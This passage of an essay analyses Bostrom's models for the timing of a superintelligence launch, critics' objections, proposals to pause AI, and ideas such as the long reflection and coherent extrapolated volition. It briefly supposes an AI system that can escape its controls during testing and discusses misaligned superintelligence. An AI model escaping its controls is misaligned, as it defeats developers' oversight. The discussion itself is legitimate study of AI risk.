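The launch would come considerably later under the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little. In the simplest case, a 30-year-old who was certain to reach 70 would gain nothing from the extra centuries. Launching would be worthwhile only if it made life better. If it made life twice as good, the highest risk worth taking would be 50%.

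Bostrom replies that people undervalue old age because it now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that he also used in his essay on posthumans. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health, and those still alive a year later would give up even less. This is good evidence that people want to keep living past 70, but much weaker evidence about whether they would still want to at 700.

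### Putting an unrated life back into the calculation

In these models, a launch either kills people or gives them a long life of known quality. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies, a 30% chance of 1,400 ordinary healthy years, and a 20% chance of a life that present measures of quality can't rate. Perhaps people's minds have merged, or they no longer value anything they value now. These probabilities are invented for illustration. If the unrated life has a value of x, launching is worth

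0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1,400 + 0.2x = 420 + 0.2x.

Never launching is worth 40, so launching wins unless x is below −1,900.

In a model with only two outcomes, success and death, the unrated life must be counted as one of them or dropped. Counting it as a success gives launching a value of 700 years, because half the probability then leads to 1,400 years. Counting it as no better than death gives 420, and dropping it and rescaling the other probabilities gives 525. All three treatments favour launching, so leaving out the unrated life might seem safe.

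But that depends on whether people can rule out a value below −1,900. A life could be that bad if it were long enough, and a technology that could extend good lives could also extend bad ones. Over 1,400 years, each year would only have to be about 1.4 times as bad as an ordinary healthy year is good. Bostrom requires his quality weights to be positive, so his models can't represent a life that is worse than death. Several critics objected to this, and one suggested that the powerful might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. We can already recognize that outcome as terrible, but an unrated life is harder to deal with because the people choosing may not know whether it would be terrible or wonderful.

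The break-even value also changes sharply with the other inputs. With no discounting, launching now wins unless the unrated life is extraordinarily bad. If we discount future years by 3%, the known outcomes contribute only 0.3 × 32.6 = 9.8, compared with 18.2 for never launching, so launching now wins only if the unrated life is worth more than 42. That is higher than the 32.6 for a successful launch, the best outcome people know how to rate. Someone who leaves the unrated life out would see that the recommendation had changed, but not how much it now depended on the missing value.

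Even the 1,400-year lifespan is less measurable than it looks. The death rate comes from real data, but nobody has lived that long, and the philosophers who debate enhancement disagree about what such a life would be like. The models assume that every year after the launch has the same quality, which avoids this disagreement.

In his conclusion, Bostrom even says that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions, because such a system might not kill everyone. If it left each person a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years, for example, the expected 70 years would still exceed 40. But this assumes that life under a misaligned superintelligence would be worth as much as life after a successful launch. Life under such a system seems to be the kind that nobody should assume they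 can rate.

### Future people, preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade others that the far future matters, and Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for reckless conclusions even if he says he was only exploring one perspective. Other readers made similar complaints, and some found the perspective so implausible that they saw little point in exploring it.

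Bostrom told these readers that he doesn't consider this perspective correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately can help when ethics is complicated. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their existing citizens than to benefiting everyone who might ever live. The readers agreed that governments care less about future people, but replied that this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. They are right, because a government can spend most of its budget on current voters and still regard the end of its country as a disaster.

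Even modest concern for later generations changes the recommended date considerably. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the undiscounted model recommends launching after about nine years, at a risk of 32%, for an expected 774 years of life each. One reader suggested considering what would happen if people gave up 10% of those years for future generations. By the paper's formula, they could then wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%, and still expect nearly 700 years each.

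If only humanity's survival matters, the wait can be much longer. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compares the danger of launching with the other dangers humanity faces while waiting. In a model of this kind, people should keep waiting as long as another year of safety research improves humanity's chances by more than the year's other dangers reduce them. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year, and research cuts an initial launch risk of 50% by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years and the risk at launch is just under 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, counting only the years lived by people now alive gave a delay of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 18.6%. Binder still found that risks of a few per cent could easily be worth taking, and warned that selfish actors should accept even larger ones.

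Häggström also objects that the models measure wellbeing and largely leave out what people want. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That reply covers only concern for people already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, which he acknowledges would need a separate analysis.

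The most serious objection, from Häggström, is that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and that the paper does not address this. When another critic complained that the surgery analogy ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help them decide. This defends the analysis, but someone who rejects a launch, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, still bears the risk if other people go ahead.

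Consent also matters because the benefits might be unequal. If only one person in ten received the new medicine, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no additional years.

Another critic used one of the paper's footnotes to make a related point. Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe represent the expected fraction of people who die, so a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Nearly everyone would call the second launch mass murder, yet it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results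 are the same. He also pointed out that the second launch produces a very unequal outcome. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the models don't include. If those considerations can make the second launch wrong, they might make the first wrong too.

Critics also complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. The paper calculates how such a breakthrough would change the best launch date, but its main results assume that none will come. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far. If a breakthrough is reasonably likely, the first model's figure of 40 years is too low, and the launch dates from the later models are too early.

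### Proposals to slow down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is the most drastic proposal Bostrom discusses, and his models rarely support making such a ban permanent. Even with a starting risk of 99%, the best time to launch in the undiscounted version is after about 16 years if safety improves by 10% a year. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, moving research into secret or military projects, or never ending. He adds that computing hardware might keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

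He is more favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead, since it ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. He therefore allows that rivals such as the United States and China might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

Häggström worries about how AI companies will use Bostrom's paper. He criticizes both Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong, but insists that developers have to keep making it more capable. Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to hurry.

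Bostrom's models only partly support a company that wants to hurry. In most cases, the best policy in these models is to pause once AGI exists, and they leave open whether companies should slow down before then. When Bostrom lets people choose the length of Phase 1, the period before AGI, they can shorten it but not extend it, so he compares hurrying with the default pace but not with a slower one.

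Even a successful pause would leave the expected-value calculation incomplete. Suppose a developer tests a new system, finds that it can escape its controls, and postpones the launch until researchers fix the problem. The developer would have followed the testing policy correctly and learned something about the probability of catastrophe, but couldn't learn from the test what value to give a life that current moral standards can't evaluate.

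## The long reflection: waiting until we can judge

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity put off irreversible choices until it knows better how to judge them. People would first reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level, a state Ord calls existential security. They would then spend a long period, the "long reflection", working out what is worth aiming for before doing anything like settling the galaxy.

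Ord set out these stages in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines people "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* cites very different estimates of how long this would take: Ord's "centuries (or more)", Hilary Greaves and colleagues' suggestion of tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill's "perhaps... a million years".

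Ord described the reflection in more detail in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He wants philosophy, politics, religion and civil society to keep improving morality in the very messy way they have for thousands of years, without a formal structure. People could keep adopting ordinary inventions and would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they found that the risk was low or unavoidable, or found a safer version.

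Dai thinks the word "reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as if people only needed more time to think. He thinks humans are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate, so they have to correct these flaws before they can trust their conclusions. Ord largely agrees, and considers this correction part of the long reflection. But he would make humanity safe first, whereas Dai doubts that humanity can be safe until it has mostly corrected these flaws, because until then people might get stuck with a wrong answer or stop reflecting early out of overconfidence.

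MacAskill has since proposed a more general aim, which he calls viatopia in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* Viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, MacAskill thinks a society can seek knowledge, wealth, peace and a low risk of catastrophe before it knows what it will use them for. He thinks it should also keep many futures possible and help people examine their values. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take, but it needn't last long, because advanced AI might let people do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

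MacAskill defines viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Nobody can apply this definition if some of the possible futures can't be assigned a value by present standards. The teenager doesn't need to calculate an expected value, since education helps her on nearly every completion of her preferences. Wealth and technology, which are also on MacAskill's list, are less safe than education because they would also help a society reach a terrible future. They are useful only if the society's judgement improves as well.

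### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why comparing average benefits isn't enough when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a government can flood a valley for a reservoir or leave it wild, and doesn't know how much people will value wild valleys in twenty years. It can still build the reservoir later if it waits, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two plans ignores this and will flood valleys too often. Leaving the valley wild has an additional value, called option value, as long as people may learn something that would change the decision. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

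The same reasoning applies to an irreversible act that people can't yet evaluate. Suppose the act is worth either +100 or −100 with equal chances, as in the posthuman case, and that waiting to find out which figure is right loses 5 units of value.

| | Good act (1/2) | Bad act (1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Wait, then judge correctly | +95 | −5 | 45 |

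Roden's posthuman creators could learn only by acting, but here people learn first. They may still judge wrongly. If r is the probability that their later judgement is right, they will go ahead with a good act with probability r and with a bad one with probability 1 − r. Waiting is then worth

½ × 100r − ½ × 100(1 − r) − 5 = 50(2r − 1) − 5.

This is positive only when r exceeds 0.55. If the later judgement is no better than a coin toss, waiting loses 5. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting gains 25. Each increase of 0.01 in r adds 1, so another period of reflection that gives up 5 is worthwhile only if it raises r by more than 0.05.

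The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally likely. If people would approve of a good act with probability a and a bad one with probability b, waiting is worth 50(a − b) − 5. If reflection made people approve of everything, a and b would both be 1, and waiting would lose 5 even though everyone ended up confident and in agreement.

### Predicting the verdict instead of waiting for it

Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a way to use the results of reflection without waiting for people to reflect. A superintelligent AI would predict what humanity would want after reflection and act on the prediction. The AI's designers wouldn't need to know the right values, only how it should look for them.

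In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is to have B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's volition is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act where different people's predicted wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so the AI wouldn't simply count votes.

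Yudkowsky described three ways in which a volition can be hard to act on:

- Spread: it is unpredictable, perhaps because it depends on decisions the person hasn't made yet.
- Muddle: it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both if they got a banana and if they didn't.
- Distance: it is hard to explain to the person as they are now. At a long distance, they would find their own volition incomprehensible.

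The AI would leave options open where humanity's course was unpredictable. It would stop safely instead of guessing if the whole prediction became too chaotic.

Yudkowsky also considered values that people can't yet grasp. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with them. In general, he wanted it to be easier for distant future selves to veto something than to demand it. He would use values we can't yet grasp mainly as a reason to hold back, unlike successionists, who treat them as a reason for drastic change.

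Whether vetoes should be this easy depends on the stakes. Suppose a cautious rule approves 60% of good acts and 5% of bad ones, while a permissive rule approves 90% and 35%. In the example, waiting is worth 22.5 under either rule. But if a bad act is worth −1,000 instead of −100, waiting is worth 0 under the cautious rule and −135 under the permissive one. Caution has a further drawback if leaving things alone would also be disastrous.

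Prediction saves time but adds another source of error. Suppose that real reflection would be right 90% of the time, and that the AI predicts its verdict correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The AI's answer is then right 82% of the time, including the 1% of cases where the errors cancel. Acting on it immediately is worth 32, while waiting is worth 35 after subtracting 5 for the delay. Prediction would be better if the delay reduced the value by more than 8. This assumes that people can build such an AI safely, which Yudkowsky considered harder than deciding what it should do.

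### A theorem about refining values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, thinking about one's values before acting is worthwhile if it takes no time or other resources. The result is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under standard conditions, free information about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility.

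In their model, a person starts with options that she has described only roughly. She refines one of them, A, by distinguishing two ways of carrying it out and valuing each separately. She doesn't know beforehand what distinction she will find or how she will value the two versions, but she has probabilities for the possible results. The theorem needs two main conditions:

- The refinement reflection principle: the present value of A equals the value she expects A to have after refinement. In symbols, U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂], where u₁ and u₂ are the refined values and q is the probability that doing A would mean doing the first version.
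- Refinement uncertainty: there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

If A is currently her best option, these conditions guarantee that refining it raises the expected value of her best option, because the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. Suppose A is worth 10 and q is one half. There is a half chance that both versions will turn out to be worth 10, and a half chance that one will be worth 14 and the other 6. The expected value of A is still 10, as the reflection principle requires. But if one version turns out to be worth 14, she can choose that version, so the expected value of her best option is ½ × 10 + ½ × 14 = 12.

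If each round of refining causes some loss and brings a smaller gain than the last, she should continue until the next expected gain is below the loss. If the rounds would bring gains of 6, 3 and 1.5, and each causes a loss of 2, she should do two rounds for a net gain of 5.

London and Mohseni also apply the model to values that a person can't weigh against each other, such as honesty and compassion. Suppose she can tell a friend a painful truth or keep quiet. On reflection, she realizes there are two ways to tell it.

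| | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 3 | 6 |
| Tell the truth | 8 | 2 |
| Tell it gently, in private | 8.5 | 7 |
| Tell it bluntly, in company | 7.5 | −3 |

Telling the truth gently is better than every other option for both honesty and compassion, so she can choose it without an exchange rate between the two values, and it is best on every completion. She seemed to need an exchange rate at first because telling the truth is better for honesty, while keeping quiet is better for compassion.

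They prove that refinement has some chance of finding such an option if the person's uncertainty includes a range of results in which one exists. They reasonably call this condition mild, since it fails only if she is sure that no such option is possible. But the theorem doesn't show that the chance is large, and it could be one in a million. The method also requires her to rank the options by each value separately, which she couldn't do for a future that honesty and compassion don't apply to.

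London and Mohseni illustrate bargaining with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. If the two treat it as a single thing, one person's gain is the other's loss, and they might split it in half. Then they realize that the arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind. Suppose each gives 80% of the orange's value to the preferred part and 20% to the other, with value proportional to the amount received. Half an orange is worth 0.5 to each of them, but if each takes the preferred part, both get 0.8. London and Mohseni prove that both sides can expect to gain from refinement under the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The proof assumes that the two sides start with symmetrical preferences and might discover that they weight the parts differently. The more their preferences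 diverge, the more they gain. A related theorem shows that refining a zero-sum game raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium, provided that some versions of the game might be better for both players.

The single-person theorem supports a long reflection less than it first appears to. The reflection principle starts with U₀(A), the present value of the option, but an unevaluable outcome has no present value. The person must also be able to choose between the versions she discovers. Suppose A is launching a technology, and she learns that it will lead to a future worth either 14 or 6. If she can't control which one she gets, A is still worth 10. Learning about the two futures helps only if she can find out which is coming or steer towards the better one.

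The theorem also measures the gain using the refined values themselves. Suppose that both versions are really worth 10, but a random mood leads her to value one at 14 and the other at 6. Her average is still 10, so she satisfies the reflection principle, and picking the 14 counts as an improvement under the theorem. The model therefore assumes that refinement makes her values more accurate, or at least more authoritative, so it can't be used to determine whether r in the earlier example is above one half. London and Mohseni say that they are modelling people who specify commitments they already endorse, not people whose values a transformative experience has changed. Much of the change in values during a reflection lasting thousands of years could be transformative.

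### Whether reflection would converge

People who reflect may reach different conclusions. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill's hope that well-informed people with a vast amount of time, and perhaps improved minds, would converge on the correct moral view if there is one. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that we should not expect most people with power to converge on the correct view and act on it, even in reasonably good conditions.

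People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these help with almost any aim, so the agreement may break down when technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. For someone who values only pleasure, the best possible life might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences in it. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences might see little value in that life. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

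They don't find past moral progress very reassuring. People with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Even if it has, much of the progress came from oppressed groups that campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

Their main argument covers both the case where moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks and the case where they don't. If such facts exist, people may converge on them, but the truth may be so strange that people won't want to act on it or even learn it. If they don't exist, people who start from different values have little reason to end up in the same place. Even two people who both came to believe only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently.

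In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) question whether people should plan for convergence at all. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They give coherent extrapolated volition as an example of a proposal that relies on it. They cite evidence that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. They would therefore treat disagreement as permanent and rely on courts, negotiation and other institutions that let people live together without sharing values.

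Their evidence shows that reflection on a human timescale often fails to produce agreement, but it can't show whether thousands of years of reflection would. *Bounded Morality* (2026) also offers a more hopeful explanation of some disagreements. Two people with the same values may disagree because neither can think about everything. One might consider more of the beings an action affects, while the other follows its consequences further into the future. With more time or better tools, each could do both.

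Agreement is also an imperfect guide to whether moral judgements are accurate. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), humans and AIs might converge on some moral judgements because both can test their views against reasons and counterexamples. But if they agreed on little, that wouldn't disprove universal moral truths, since either side could be badly mistaken. Close agreement wouldn't prove much either if the AIs had learned their ethics from human writing, because they might have copied human mistakes.

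People who never agree about what is good may still be able to trade, especially if they want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both might get nearly everything they want.

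But in London and Mohseni's bargaining model, each side cares only about its own share, whereas people's moral views usually also cover what others do with their shares. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes one camp that wants the future to stay recognizably human and another that wants worthy successors to humanity. The first camp might accept a galaxy of successors in exchange for the Milky Way if it thinks that galaxy would merely be empty of value, but it may refuse any trade if it thinks the galaxy would be full of suffering.

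### What waiting costs and whether it can last

People will die while others reflect, and Bostrom's models include the years of life they lose. In the example, if the loss from waiting is 30 instead of 5, r has to exceed 0.8. If the loss is 50, waiting brings no gain even with perfect judgement. MacAskill can reply that AI might compress thousands of years of thought into a much shorter time. Ord can't use that reply as easily, because he wants the reflection to come before superintelligence. He hopes that narrower and safer tools could help instead, but they might not speed up the reflection as much.

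A pause also has to last long enough for someone to act on its result. A rival might act first, or people might reach a verdict and ignore it. Let k be the probability that the verdict decides what happens, and suppose that otherwise people either do nothing or act without regard to the verdict, which is worth 0 on average in the example. Waiting is then worth

50k(2r − 1) − 5.

If k is one half, r has to exceed 0.6. If k is 0.1, even perfect judgement only breaks even.

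MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons why people might ignore the verdict of a long reflection. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers in the same way. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Better arguments may not help if people lack the knowledge to follow them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

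The deaths and the risk of an early end mean that the eventual judgement must be more accurate for waiting to be worthwhile, but they don't make that judgement less accurate.

### Who directs the reflection

Other objections do lower r. Holding back superintelligence everywhere might require powerful institutions, and whoever ran them could influence what people concluded. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* points out that creating a political order capable of removing the great risks is the kind of decision people are supposed to consider during the reflection. The same is true of improving people's minds so that they can reflect better. People would therefore have to make some of the most important choices before they were ready to judge them.

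Suppose free reflection would reach the right verdict 90% of the time, but there is a 40% chance that some group fixes the verdict in advance, and its verdict is as likely to be wrong as right. Then r falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the value of waiting falls from 35 to 19. This calculation understates the danger, because the group might also prevent anyone from reviewing its decision later.

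*The long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that limits on physical progress might also undermine rationality and moral progress, because moral thinking may depend on contact with new conditions. The economist Robin Hanson is one of the most forceful critics, as the title of Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, suggests. Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed the policy Hanson attacks, which would ban all new technology until people have proved it safe or finished reflecting.

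Ord also thinks that leaving the process informal makes it harder to capture. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a similar case for leaving the work to many people, who have different blind spots and can point out one another's mistakes. The commenter worries that this would stop working if a few AI systems with similar opinions did most of the thinking.

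These are good reasons to spread the reflection widely, but they don't fully answer the objection. Even if the discussion is informal, someone has to enforce the ban on superintelligence, and they would need a reason to give up that power when the reflection ended.

### What a correct judgement would match

A more basic objection is that there may be nothing for reflection to discover. So far, r has been the probability of judging the act correctly. If there is no correct judgement, r is undefined rather than low, and the value of waiting that we calculated from it is undefined too.

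One reply is to define a correct judgement as the one a person would make after reflecting in a way they endorse. Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* debated this. One compared reflection to factoring an enormous number into primes. Someone might follow the best method they know for a century and still miss a factor, or a hypnotist might convince them of a wrong answer. Another replied that reflection might determine what a person's values are, whereas a number's factors are the same whatever method anyone uses to find them.

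If reflection determines a person's values, its verdict is correct by definition, and r is 1. But a person could endorse several ways of reflecting that lead to different verdicts. For example, they might reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they read Western or Eastern philosophy first. An act could then be worth +100 by one process and −100 by the other, with nothing to show which is right.

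Reflection is still useful, because people can find factual mistakes and contradictions, and can look for acts that every process they endorse would lead them to approve. Suppose that the processes agree on half of all irreversible acts, and that people judge those acts correctly 90% of the time. If they don't do the other acts, waiting is worth ½ × 40 − 5 = 15 more than never acting. They don't need to put a value on the disputed acts, because they don't do them. But waiting gains them less if the processes agree on fewer acts.

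Reflection may change people's values as well as inform them. The meaning of r then depends on which values we judge by. If we judge by the values people will hold at the end, r is close to 1 even if the process was a form of brainwashing, as in the vampire case. If we judge by present values, every change counts as an error. One commenter considered tying the future to the values of 2026, but noted that an earlier civilization with the same idea might have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. If we judge by the correct values, r has the meaning we intend, but nobody can measure it without already knowing those values.

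The dispute with Hanson may partly be about this choice of standard. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* argues that Hanson could accept that a long reflection would make the future better by current values and still oppose it, because he isn't trying to make the future good by those values. If so, the disagreement wouldn't be settled by better evidence about how reflection would go.

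Yudkowsky's idea of distance partly avoids the problem. If reflection reaches a conclusion that present people would readily accept once someone explained it, the present and later standards agree, and people can act on it with some confidence. If present people would find the conclusion incomprehensible, Yudkowsky would mostly let it block actions and seldom let it prompt them. This protects people from a reflection that has gone wrong, but it would also delay any great improvement they cannot yet understand.
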